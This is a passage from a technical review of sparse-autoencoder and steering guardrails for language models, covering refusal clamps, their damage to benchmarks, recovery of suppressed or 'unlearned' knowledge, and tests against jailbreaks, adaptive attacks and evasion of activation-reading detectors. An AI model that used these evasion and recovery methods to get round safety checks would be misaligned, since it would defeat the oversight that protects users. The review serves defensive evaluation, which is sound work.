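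A builder also has to count refusals of harmless requests. XSTest, a common test for this, includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) combines most of these measures in one test suite, along with social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. It compares 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 chat models. The task was to bring a chosen concept into the model's text, not to block harm. Stronger effects generally came with more damage elsewhere, and no activation steering method had a stronger effect than a written instruction without also doing more damage. The paper also compares 13 methods on the smaller model in English and four other languages. With 11 of them, answers strayed further from the user's request in the other languages than in English, and with nine,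 answers lost more fluency. Testing only in English would therefore probably underestimate the damage.

### The refusal clamp on Phi-3 Mini

The refusal clamp of O'Brien and colleagues shows how large the damage can be. Their study dates from November 2024, and they presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. They used an SAE with 24,576 features on the output of Phi-3 Mini's sixth layer. When the model refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail, 52 features fired on at least two tokens. They clamped each of these to 12 in turn and counted refusals on 250 prompts from Wild Guard. Clamping features 22373 and 20528 raised refusals of harmful requests the most.

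The main experiments used feature 22373, clamped at 10 to balance safety and usefulness and at 12 for maximum safety. The table gives percentages. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The last row comes from a version that clamps the feature only when a separate classifier flags the prompt as unsafe.

| Setting | Harmful requests refused (Wild Guard) | Harmless requests refused (Wild Guard) | Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
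|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 58.3 | 6.0 | 21.6 | 68.8 | 65.0 | 82.5 |
| Written instruction | 69.5 | 18.1 | 55.2 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 83.5 |
| 22373 at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 58.6 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| 22373 at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 45.6 | 36.0 | 53.8 | 35.6 |
| 20528 at 12 | 79.1 | 19.5 | 34.4 | 57.5 | 55.2 | 76.9 |
| Both at 12 | 98.8 | 90.3 | 69.6 | 26.0 | 53.2 | 8.3 |
| 22373 at 12, with classifier | 85.9 | 9.1 | 22.0 | 66.2 | 65.7 | 84.7 |

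Clamping feature 22373 to 12 raised refusals of harmful Wild Guard requests by 38 percentage points and refusals of harmless ones by 62 points. Some of the harmless prompts imitate jailbreaks, using role play and elaborate scenarios, so the increase on everyday requests may be smaller. The benchmark losses are harder to discount. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, the clamp removed about three quarters of the model's score above chance. With both features clamped to 12, the model did little better than guessing. The unprotected model already refused 90.5% of XSTest's harmful questions, and the clamp at 12 raised this only to 94%.

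In the multi-turn attack, Crescendo, GPT-4o played the attacker in 90 to 110 conversations on each of five topics, with up to ten turns per conversation. The average success rate fell only to 43% with the clamp at 10, compared with 33% at 12. At 12, the rate fell from 88% to 45% for Molotov cocktails, from 80% to 40% for malware and from 67% to 43% for a racist manifesto. For the other two topics, vaccine misinformation and a text blaming women for the pay gap, the rate started below 25% and fell by only 5 to 6 points.

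The Crescendo figures are unstable, however. The written instruction held the attack to 29% in the main results, but an appendix gives 71% for the same instruction. O'Brien and colleagues say this difference points to problems with using a language model as the judge. The narrow gap between the instruction and the clamp therefore can't show which is better.

The clamp at 12 cut the success rate of PAIR, the prompt-rewriting attack, from 91% to 10%. With the clamp at 10 the rate was 41%, and at 4 it was still 87%, so only the settings that damaged the model gave much protection.

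### Where the damage came from

The model scored lower on the benchmarks because it got more questions wrong; O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among its answers. On MMLU, it chose option C far more often than before. Accuracy fell in every group of subjects, including those unrelated to dangerous topics. In high-school computer science, for example, it fell from 73% to 32%.

When the team passed activations through the SAE without clamping anything, MMLU fell by only 2.3 points and GSM8K rose slightly, so the SAE itself did not cause the damage either.

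To find out whether refusal features were the problem, O'Brien and colleagues clamped a feature for Western philosophy instead. This could lower benchmark scores even more than clamping the refusal feature did. The model also began to bring philosophy into unrelated answers, and credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. They conclude that the losses reflect a limitation of feature steering in general, not a trade-off between safety and ability. They didn't run the benchmarks with randomly chosen features, though, so it's unclear how much damage clamping an arbitrary feature to 12 would do.

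They also tried multiplying the refusal feature's own activity, hoping this would not affect texts where the feature is inactive. A factor of 500 reduced the MMLU score to 1.8%. The feature is presumably slightly active on many ordinary questions, so a large enough factor strongly affects the model's behavior on those questions too.

### Gentler and more selective clamps

O'Brien and colleagues concluded that researchers must understand and address these losses before anyone can deploy the technique, though some of their own results weaken that conclusion. When the classifier decided whether to apply the technique to each prompt, the model kept nearly all of its benchmark scores and still refused 86% of harmful requests. However, the classifier came from the creators of Wild Guard and also judged the refusals, so it may do worse on other prompts. The team tested this version only on single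 prompts.

Low clamps did much less damage. The team clamped both refusal features to 4 and tested them against Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which automatically searches for text that makes a model comply when added to a request. The attack's success rate fell from 54% to 13%, while the model's score dropped 3 points on MMLU and rose 2 on GSM8K. But the search had targeted the model without the clamps, so the result doesn't show how well they would hold against an attack adapted to them.

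Results from later methods weaken the conclusion further. CC-Delta mostly preserved general knowledge at gentle settings, Dynamic SAE Guardrails kept over 99% of it, and capping did not lower scores on four tests. The severe losses on Phi-3 Mini therefore seem to come from pushing one feature by a large, constant amount, and other ways of changing activations need not cause them.

### Written answers and multiple choice

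O'Brien and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, using refusal feature 28305. Raising the clamp from 2.5 to 3 lowered the MMLU score from 59% to 53% and the GSM8K score from 61% to 7%. At 4, the model still scored 40% on MMLU but almost nothing on GSM8K. An MMLU answer is a single letter, while GSM8K requires a written solution, where an error in one step can ruin every step after it. A builder who looked only at MMLU would therefore greatly underestimate the damage from this clamp.

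The same problem appears with dense steering. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using settings chosen to lower scores on each of three multiple-choice tests by at most 3 points. These settings lowered GSM8K scores by an average of 10 points. Raj used only 64 GSM8K problems, and the decline was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases, so the average is more informative than any single case. In 12 of 288 groups of three steered answers, at least one answer was still going after 4,096 tokens.

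Multiple-choice tests can also exaggerate the benefit. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) reports that steering two models towards refusal made them choose the refusing option much more often, but didn't increase refusals in their written answers. Similarly, Raj found that the average refusal score of written answers, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 2.62 without steering and 2.51 with steering towards refusal.

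Harabor, Ye and colleagues made the same observation about damage in *Ghost Hunt* (November 24, 2026), when they tried to use steering to switch off backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the prompt. They tested 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters and found no single push that switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. They also found that multiple-choice benchmarks could miss the damage to written answers.

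### Harmless steering can weaken refusals

Steering can also damage a model's existing safety training. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful requests, in ten categories, that the models refused without steering. They pushed the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Falcon 3 7B along 1,000 random directions. Llama gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time and Qwen 3.8%. These figures exclude incoherent replies, which the judge counted as safe.

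The team next amplified 1,000 SAE features in Llama, one at a time. The average was again 4.6%, and 817 of the features produced a harmful answer to at least one request. The features that did so most often had harmless-sounding labels, such as brand identity or verbs expressing possibility. In one example, amplifying a feature for Portuguese made the model answer in Portuguese, as intended, but also comply with a harmful request.

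Ordinary checks would not have revealed the problem. The steering vector was three quarters as long as an average activation, yet it lowered Llama's MMLU score by less than 1%. The harmful features' directions had almost no similarity to a known refusal direction, so comparing directions wouldn't have identified them. Features that worked on one request often failed on others, so a short list of test requests could easily miss them.

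Korznikov and colleagues amplified features at every token. Setting a feature to zero usually changes the activation much less and may be safer, though a strong negative clamp can change it just as much. A guardrail against biological weapons could therefore make a model more willing to help with fraud, the category in which steering Llama along random directions most often made it comply (13%). A builder needs to test the model on every kind of harm it should refuse, including those the guardrail doesn't target.

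Side effects can also make a model safer. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) examines a method that steers a model during fine-tuning to keep it from acquiring an unwanted trait. MMLU scores and coherence stayed almost unchanged, but steering against hallucination lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 39 to 85 points on three models. Steering against sycophancy caused small changes whose direction depended on the model and the safety test. Unchanged knowledge scores are therefore weak evidence that refusals are unchanged. Some newer methods are designed to control these side effects directly. *STR* (2026) describes one, OPIUM, that adjusts a steering vector to keep the model's internal state close to a safer reference on chosen prompts.

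### When better refusals are really errors

Ideally, a model would also decline factual questions when it doesn't know the answer and answer the rest. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino tested whether SAE features could improve this balance in Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 model. Steering one feature had no effect. Removing 200 features, about 0.3% of the dictionary, had an effect 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than removing random ones.

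This looked like strong evidence that the features controlled when the model declined. Vicentino then had Claude check whether the answers were correct. On questions about people and things the model should have recognised, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and correct ones fell from 8% to 0%. The remaining replies, presumably mostly refusals, fell from 30% to 23%. The model was making up more answers, but someone who counted only refusals would have seen fewer unnecessary ones and called it an improvement.

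If the chosen features outperform random ones, this shows only that they have a particular effect, which may not be the intended one. The builder of a safety guardrail should also check whether the model's refusals make sense and whether its answers to harmless requests are still correct.

### Detecting a concept and editing it

This kind of damage is easy to see in image generators. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, studied four ways of using SAEs to stop a model from drawing particular objects, such as horses. The SAEs located the objects well, but suppressing the features corrupted the pictures. An automated judge found visual defects in 43% to 61% of the edited images, compared with 1% to 2% of unedited ones. On a smaller sample edited with one of the methods, human judges found defects in 91%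 of the images, while the automated judge found them in only 40%.

The edits pushed activations well outside their normal range. At a typical strength, 19% to 84% of the edited values fell outside the range of the original ones, depending on the method. Cassano and colleagues therefore used the SAE only to find the image patches that contained the object, then replaced the activations of those patches with activations from elsewhere in the same image. This lowered the defect rate to between 8% and 22.5%.

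With three of the four methods, the replacement also removed objects about as well as suppression or better, succeeding 85% to 94% of the time. With the fourth, neither approach succeeded more than about 14% of the time.

This remedy has no obvious equivalent for text, because swapping one word's activation for another's would change the sentence. But a text guardrail can avoid any damage from editing by using features only to flag requests, which it then refuses, as Zhang and colleagues' system does.

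### Comparing guardrails at the same loss

Almost any guardrail can look safer than another if its builder turns up the strength. For example, O'Brien and colleagues tested two refusal features in Llama 3.1 8B, numbered 22992 and 28305. With either feature clamped to 4, the model solved fewer than 1% of the GSM8K problems. Refusal rates alone don't show this damage. They make the first feature seem better, because the model refused 88% of harmful Wild Guard requests with it and 84% with the second.

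For a fair comparison, the builder fixes the allowed loss first and then asks how much safety each guardrail provides within it. Let s be a guardrail's setting, including its features, layers and strength. Let Uₖ(s) be the score on utility measure k, with Uₖ(0) the score without the guardrail and εₖ the allowed loss. The builder looks for the setting that gives

the highest safety(s), subject to Uₖ(0) − Uₖ(s) ≤ εₖ for every k

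The limit has to apply to each measure separately. If a guardrail lowers the scores for knowledge by 1 point, instruction following by 1 and fluency by 28, the average loss is 10 points, which might seem acceptable even though the text is ruined.

Suppose a clamp may worsen results by at most 5 points on each of MMLU, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and the two measures of harmless requests. For both features, the highest strength that O'Brien and colleagues tested on Llama within that limit is 1.5. At that strength, the model refuses 73% of harmful requests with feature 28305 and 70% with feature 22992, compared with 60% without a clamp. Both gains are modest, and feature 28305 is now ahead, which reverses the earlier order.

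In the Phi-3 Mini table, only the clamp with the classifier passes the same limit. The written instruction would pass on the three benchmarks alone, but it raised refusals of harmless XSTest questions by 34 points, so the choice of measures can determine which guardrail does best.

Raj's procedure for steering vectors adds safeguards against lucky results. Adapted to a guardrail, it has five steps:

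1. Choose the utility measures and the allowed loss on each before running any tests.
2. Try many settings on one set of prompts, and reject any whose loss might exceed the limit once sampling error is taken into account.
3. Pick the safest remaining setting and change nothing afterwards.
4. Test it on new prompts, both harmful and harmless, and report a failure instead of choosing again.
5. Run further tests that played no part in the choice, including written answers.

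The fourth step matters a great deal. With a limit of 1 point, only 9 of Raj's 24 chosen settings still had the intended effect and stayed within the limit on new questions. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 did, and with a limit of 5 points, 43 of 56 did. O'Brien and colleagues chose their features on 250 prompts from the same Wild Guard test set they used for their main results, so their refusal rates may be slightly too high.

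Some of Raj's failures at the 1-point limit may have occurred because the tests had too few questions. Suppose a guardrail changes whether the model is right on 6% of 1,500 questions, with equal numbers of gains and losses. The true loss is zero, but the 95% margin of error is about 1.2 points (1.96 × √(0.06/1,500)), so the test can't rule out a loss of more than 1 point. A builder who wants a limit this strict needs a test with many more questions.

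The comparison also needs a control that uses the same number of random features, changes the activations by the same amount and acts on the same tokens. It also helps if the random features are active on the test prompts. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) reports that, on multiple-choice questions, the effect of a chosen feature grew steadily with steering strength in 51.8% of cases, compared with 46.6% for random active features. A steady response to strength is therefore weak evidence that a feature is special.

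Raj also used a stricter control, in which random directions had to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real ones did. The real directions raised the average probability of the intended answer by about 12 points, while the random ones had almost no effect. If random features made a model refuse as many harmful requests as a guardrail's chosen features did, with the same loss of utility, the builder would have no evidence that the choice of features mattered.

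## Why harmful behaviour can survive when its features are suppressed

If suppressing a guardrail's chosen features reduces harmful behaviour much more than suppressing random ones, this shows that the chosen features influence the behaviour, but the model may still be able to produce it without them.

*SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (Cui, Shen and Yang, 2026) distinguishes a causal handle from a complete bottleneck. A set of features is a causal handle if changing it changes the behaviour. It is a complete bottleneck only if nothing can bring the behaviour back while the features stay suppressed. A single good experiment can establish that a set of features is a handle, but establishing that it is a bottleneck is much harder, because the claim covers every internal state that could arise, including those nobody has tried.

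### Two features that do the same job

A toy example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose features A and B both have activity 5 when a user asks about weapons, and the later layers turn them into a harmful answer with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = 2(z_A + z_B) − 5

The table shows what happens to p at different values of A and B.

| Feature A | Feature B | s | Probability of a harmful answer |
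|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 15 | Over 99.9% |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 0 | 0 | −5 | 0.7% |
| −5 | 5 | −5 | 0.7% |
| −5 | 10 | 5 | 99.3% |

Setting feature A or feature B to zero on its own barely changes the output. A builder who tested one feature at a time might conclude that neither has a causal effect and discard both, although suppressing them together would stop nearly all the harmful answers.

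Clamping A to −5, by contrast, almost eliminates the harmful answers. This makes A look necessary for them, but B is still at 5 and the clamp is only cancelling it out. If another wording of the request raises B to 10, the harmful answer returns while A stays at −5, so a builder who monitored only A would see nothing wrong.

### Splitting and absorption

SAEs can produce this kind of redundancy by dividing one concept among several features, which researchers call feature splitting. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, attribute feature splitting partly to the number of features in the SAE. If the SAE has more features than the layer has concepts, either some features never fire or several represent the same concept.

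Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found distinct features with nearly identical directions. The problem was worse among the features that contribute most to the SAE's total activity. When two features have almost the same direction, later layers respond to their sum, so setting one to zero leaves the other's contribution in place.

Absorption is a different problem, which can arise when one concept always implies another. For example, every text about anthrax weapons is also about weapons. Suppose the general concept has direction (1, 0), the specific one has direction (0, 1), and a text about anthrax weapons has activation (1, 1). An SAE could represent this activation with two features, one for each concept, both at 1. The sparsity penalty, which adds up each feature's activity times the length of its direction, would be 1 + 1 = 2.

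The SAE could instead give the anthrax feature the direction (1, 1) and leave the weapons feature inactive. The reconstruction is just as good and the penalty is only √2, or about 1.41, so training favours this solution. The weapons feature then fires on most texts about weapons but not on those about anthrax. A guardrail that clamps the weapons feature only when it fires would miss the anthrax texts, and readers could not tell this from the feature's label.

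Refusal can also involve several features. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) breaks one model's refusal direction down into features for hedging, official language, politeness, the first person and apology, among others. Only one of these features accounted for the direction's causal effect, and it promotes the word "As", which typically begins the model's refusals. A feature that seems to control refusal may therefore affect how a refusal begins more than whether the model refuses.

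In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked for small sets of features that strongly affect refusal. They acknowledge that keeping the sets small may have left out other features relevant to harm and refusal.

### Compensation in later layers

Even if a guardrail suppresses every relevant feature at one layer, the other layers can partly compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) switched off one attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and found that another layer compensated. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same effect in several models but described it as imperfect and noisy.

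Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer an explanation. They had four chat models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judge whether statements were true or false, and measured the gap between each model's scores for the right and wrong verdicts. They then gave the one or two most influential neurons in each model the values those neurons would have had for the opposite statement. This removed 53% to 57% of the gap. These neurons therefore had a large effect on the verdict, but part of the signal did not pass through them.

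The team then examined units in later layers. Within the normal range of activations, a later unit's contribution to the verdict followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal from the influential neurons. It is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. The other two numbers are fixed for each unit: "own" is what the unit contributes independently of the signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight, which normally opposes the signal.

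Suppose the influential neurons add 10 to the correct verdict's lead and a counterweight with γ = −2 subtracts 2, for a total of 8. Removing the neurons' signal also removes the counterweight's opposition, so the total falls by 8 instead of 10. The 2-point difference comes from the counterweight, which was already active before the removal, although it looks as if a backup has switched on. Of the 81 later units that the signal could reach, 68 followed this pattern reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights.

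This is mildly encouraging for people building guardrails, because compensation that grows steadily with the strength of the intervention is easier to predict than a backup that switches on suddenly. But these experiments were about true and false statements, so they don't show how much a model would compensate for the loss of a harmful feature.

Knowledge of a single fact can also be spread widely. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, found that models recall facts through several paths. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, removing a fact required intervening on 44 to 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested. When the researchers intervened on the neurons involved in recalling who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model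 named Borges instead of García Márquez. Suppressing knowledge can therefore produce a plausible mistake instead of the refusal a builder might have hoped for.

### Information in the reconstruction error

A guardrail that adds the reconstruction error back also preserves any harmful information the error contains. This is a realistic worry because Bricken and colleagues' classifier worked about as well on the error alone as on the features.

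In June 2026, Cui and colleagues reported that in a test of refusal steering they recovered the suppressed behaviour in 95.8% of cases with the clamp still active, mainly through the reconstruction error.

However, they did this by altering the model's internal state directly, which a user who only sends prompts cannot do. Such a user can produce only the activations that some text leads to, and these may not include any that restored the behaviour. The result shows that the clamp can be bypassed, but not that a prompt can do so. Cui and colleagues describe the test as a diagnostic that needs access to the model's internals, and say it should not be read as a deployable jailbreak. An attacker with that access could switch the guardrail off instead.

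The 95.8% figure also comes from only 24 prompts, 23 of which succeeded, on the small model Gemma 2B. A reply counted as recovered if it didn't open with a refusal or a safety warning. Only 15 of the 24 replies came close to the model's original answer. Cui and colleagues say other SAEs, broader clamps or guardrails trained to resist recovery might give different results.

Changing the activations directly can also create a behaviour as well as uncover one. Korznikov and colleagues got harmful answers by pushing the activations of ordinary models in random directions, with no guardrail to get around. Some of the recoveries may therefore reflect how easily a model's behaviour can be disrupted, more than what survived the clamp.

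Despite these reservations, the result is a good reason not to treat a successful clamp as proof that a behaviour is gone. Developers who want strong assurance would need separate evidence that prompts can't trigger the behaviour through the remaining routes.

### Models that restart their answers

A model can also get around steering through the text it writes, because each new token becomes part of its input. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects while amplifying an unrelated SAE feature on every token. They set each feature's strength so that the model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Another language model scored the answers and looked for places where the steered model openly started again.

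When steered, Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of its answers, and in 3.8% its last attempt was better than its first. The four smaller models improved on their first attempt in less than 1% of answers. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 answers. In one case, Llama was asked how to calculate a probability while being steered towards body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation. The steering was still active, and the new answer contained a stray reference to a law of optics.

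The model may not need to detect the steering to restart, since reading off-topic text was evidently enough. When the team gave an unsteered model an answer that had already gone off topic, it restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the same test. But the text doesn't fully explain why the model then stayed on topic. Under the same steering, answers improved about 2.1 times as much after the model restarted on its own as when the team supplied an on-topic opening of the same length.

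The researchers also identified 26 features associated with self-correction and set them to zero. Restarts fell from 7.4% to 5.5% of answers, while zeroing random features did not reduce them. The 26 features therefore influenced the behaviour, but about three quarters of the restarts still occurred without them.

McKenzie and colleagues point out that this resistance could protect a model from hostile steering but could also interfere with steering meant to make it safer. The evidence for interference is indirect so far, because the experiments used harmless questions and steered models towards irrelevant subjects. A guardrail that produces a normal-looking refusal might trigger far fewer restarts. But telling Llama to get back on track if it went off topic raised its restart rate to 31.7%, and users can write such instructions.

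The team couldn't tell whether Llama 3.3 70B restarted more often because of its size, its architecture or its training. Builders therefore can't assume that a larger model will resist a guardrail to the same degree as the small model it was tested on.

### One direction, four behaviours

Pushing along a direction relies on features adding together and on a feature becoming more intense when scaled up. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives counterexamples to both properties. Hewitt trained a single steering vector, v₁, that made a model perform a different task at each of four strengths, one of which was writing with a negative tone. Adding α₁v₁ steered only for the first task, α₂v₁ only for the second, and so on. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered for a task of their own but, when added together, steered for an unrelated third task.

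This is possible because the layers after the intervention are not linear. For example, a few neurons can compute

b(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − 2 ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(x − 3)

where x is the strength of the push. This function is 0 up to x = 1, rises to 1 at x = 2, and returns to 0 at x = 3 and beyond. A behaviour that depends on b would appear at a strength of 2 and vanish at 4, where another group of neurons could produce something different. Hewitt's vectors need not work in exactly this way, but the example shows that ordinary network operations are enough.

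A harmful behaviour could disappear at one clamp strength and return at a stronger one, which tests at a single strength would miss. Two clamps that work separately could also have an unexpected effect together, which tests of one feature at a time would miss.

Because Hewitt searched for vectors with these odd properties, critics could object that the vectors may not correspond to anything the model normally uses. Hewitt sees no reason to regard SAE directions or differences between averages as more natural, and asks critics to define "natural" in a way that excludes the counterexamples. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be truly linear.

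The experiments don't show that SAE features commonly behave like these vectors. Assogba and colleagues found that CC-Delta usually made models gradually safer as its strength increased, which suggests that features can behave fairly simply over a useful range. But a builder can't assume this, and should test a guardrail at the strengths and in the combinations that users will encounter.

### Knowledge that unlearning hides

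A guardrail leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model still contains whatever dangerous knowledge it had before. Unlearning by retraining is supposed to remove that knowledge, but often seems not to. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

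In the usual test, a model chooses answer A, B, C or D. Some of the retrained models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, according to ifeng.com (凤凰网). The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

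The methods hid the knowledge in different ways. Some, which seem to include those that looked most successful on the usual test, trained the model to disrupt its own computation whenever the input was about cybersecurity, much like a backdoor. With four other methods, the answer seemed to form partway through the layers, and the model suppressed it only near the output. These four methods increased the activity of some neurons that fire on all kinds of text by a factor of 3 to 50, and in one case by a factor of hundreds.

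The suppressed answers were sometimes easy to bring back. In several models, returning a few dozen of the about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state put some of these answers back in first place. With two methods, K-FADE and CUT, removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first from between 32% and 47% to between 72% and 84%.

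*Erase or Hide?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, also finds that widely used unlearning methods create neurons that hide knowledge instead of erasing it. In 2024, Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on other facts that could not be inferred from the first group. Accuracy recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning, according to 凤凰网.

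Dynamic SAE Guardrails reduced accuracy on hazardous biology questions to about 30%, but this was also a multiple-choice score. Clamping 20 features to −500 whenever an input looks hazardous also resembles the backdoor-like disruption in the retrained models. The low score could mean that the clamp made the model bad at choosing a letter while leaving much of the relevant information intact. Comparing the probabilities of full answers and changing the question format would help check this.

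Hiding dangerous knowledge can be enough for a guardrail, since users get no help from an answer they can't obtain. The protection depends on how hard the knowledge is to recover. Most users can't alter a model's neurons or train it further, but *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), from Microsoft Research, describes testing unlearned models with only reworded questions and strategic prompts. These recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

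## Testing the guardrail against determined users

Some users will do much more than reword a question to get past a guardrail. They may paste in a jailbreak found online, rewrite a request and retry for hours, or run a copy of the defended model and have a program search for prompts that work. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the guardrail. A guardrail may stop some of these people and not others, so its attack success rate means little unless researchers also report what access the attacker had and how much time and computing power they used.

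### Copying published jailbreaks

The easiest attack is to copy a prompt that worked for someone else. To test for it, a builder needs a varied set of published jailbreaks, including some that weren't used to choose the features or set the gate. The builder then compares success rates with the guardrail on and off, using the same requests and judge. Assogba and colleagues did this with twelve fixed attacks, seven of them held out.

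A guardrail may block copied jailbreak prompts simply because they suit a different target. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) reports that nearly all public jailbreak collections target undefended models, so the people who wrote the prompts knew nothing about the guardrail. The researchers instead built a collection of attacks on particular defences. They took the attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen model and tried each one once on a Llama model behind the same defence, and only 7% worked.

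A small test can also miss rare failures. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), a retraining method cut the success rate of fixed jailbreak templates on Qwen3-8B from 62.6% to zero, but the 95% confidence interval reached 3.8%. A guardrail that fails on 2% of requests would show no failures in a test of 100 requests about 13% of the time.

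The builder should test the service as deployed, with any other steering switched on. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that steering with harmless aims, such as reducing needless refusals or making a model write in JSON, made jailbreaks more successful, even though the attackers could only send prompts and had no control over the steering.

### Rewriting and retrying

A user with only a chat window can still read each refusal, change the request and try again. If every try has the same chance q of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

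1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a guardrail blocks 98% of attempts and each attempt is independent, a user who tries 50 times has about a 64% chance of getting past it at least once.

Real tries are not independent, because some requests are much harder to get past the guardrail than others. Retrying helps little when the guardrail blocks a request every time. The table shows four hypothetical guardrails, each of which lets through 2% of single tries on average.

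| How the 2% arises | Requests answered at least once in 50 tries |
|---|---|
| Every request has a 2% chance per try | 64% |
| Half the requests have a 4% chance, and the rest never succeed | 44% |
| One request in ten has a 20% chance, and the rest never succeed | 10% |
| One request in 50 always succeeds, and the rest never do | 2% |

These guardrails would score the same on a test that tries each request once. The top row, where the attacker's chance of success is spread evenly across requests, is the worst case for the defender, as long as that chance doesn't improve with repeated attempts.

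A user's later attempts often have a better chance of getting past the guardrail than the first, because the user can build on wording that nearly worked. Resending an identical prompt may achieve nothing, because a service that always picks the most probable next token will give the same reply. The provider may also block the user's account.

*CounterSteer* (2026) tested its steering defence of the same name, which protects AI agents from prompt injection, by giving an automated attacker up to 48 tries per case against the running, defended agent. The defence held when the attacker tried to hijack the agent's tools. When the attacker tried to change the details of an action, 30.3% of individual tries succeeded, and at least one try succeeded in 13 of the 18 cases. If each try had carried an independent 30.3% chance of success, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded in all 18.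 The other five cases were evidently much harder, so extrapolating from the average success rate would have overstated how many cases the attacker could win.

A fair test of persistence lets attackers see the replies and states how many tries and turns they get. It counts a request as answered if any try succeeds, and it reports how the share of requests answered grows with the number of tries. At least some attackers should know how the guardrail works and have time to study it. Some should be people, because a person can drop a line of questioning that isn't working or notice that a partial answer is already useful, whereas an attack program follows the strategy its designers gave it.

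Researchers have tested two other guardrails against attack programs that adapt to the model's replies, though the programs weren't designed to beat these guardrails. Assogba and colleagues tested one with PAIR, and O'Brien and colleagues tested the other with both PAIR and the multi-turn attack Crescendo.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* describes a stricter procedure, in which researchers use reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, rewarding it when its prompts succeed. They train a new attacker for each combination of target model and defence, so no defence looks stronger because its attacker practised on a different one. The attacker trains on 15 kinds of harmful behaviour, and the researchers then test it on 85 others. Comparing its success on the two groups shows whether it has learned a general way past the defence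 or only how to elicit the 15 behaviours it trained on.

### Searching on a copy of the defended model

Some users can run the defended model on their own computer and have a program search for text that makes it comply, then enter that text into the real service. This is a realistic threat when a company builds its service from an open model and a public SAE, because an outsider can build a close copy of the system.

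For a fair test, the search has to run on the model with the guardrail in place. If the guardrail has a gate, the search should look for prompts that keep the gate closed and still obtain the answer. It should continue until further steps stop helping. O'Brien and colleagues' test with the search program GCG doesn't qualify because the search ran on the model without its clamps. The suffix test by Khoriaty and colleagues covered one question and 200 rounds of search.

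A defence's developers may also lack the skill or the motive to break it. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports an attack that evades a jailbreak defence whose developers had measured a 0% attack success rate in their own adaptive test. *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) reports breaking AdaSteer, the guardrail that varies its steering strength with each input, using an attack that also steers activations. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) evaded several kinds of detector that read activations, including SAE-based ones. In the ICLR 2026 version, they cut one detector's catch rate from 100% to 0% while 90% of jailbreaks succeeded. However, some designs were harder to evade, and evasion made the model worse at a complex coding task.

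A gate that reads activations could have the same weakness. Muhamed and colleagues, who developed Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), argue that such evasion works less well through a company's interface, where attackers can't see activations or gradients. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

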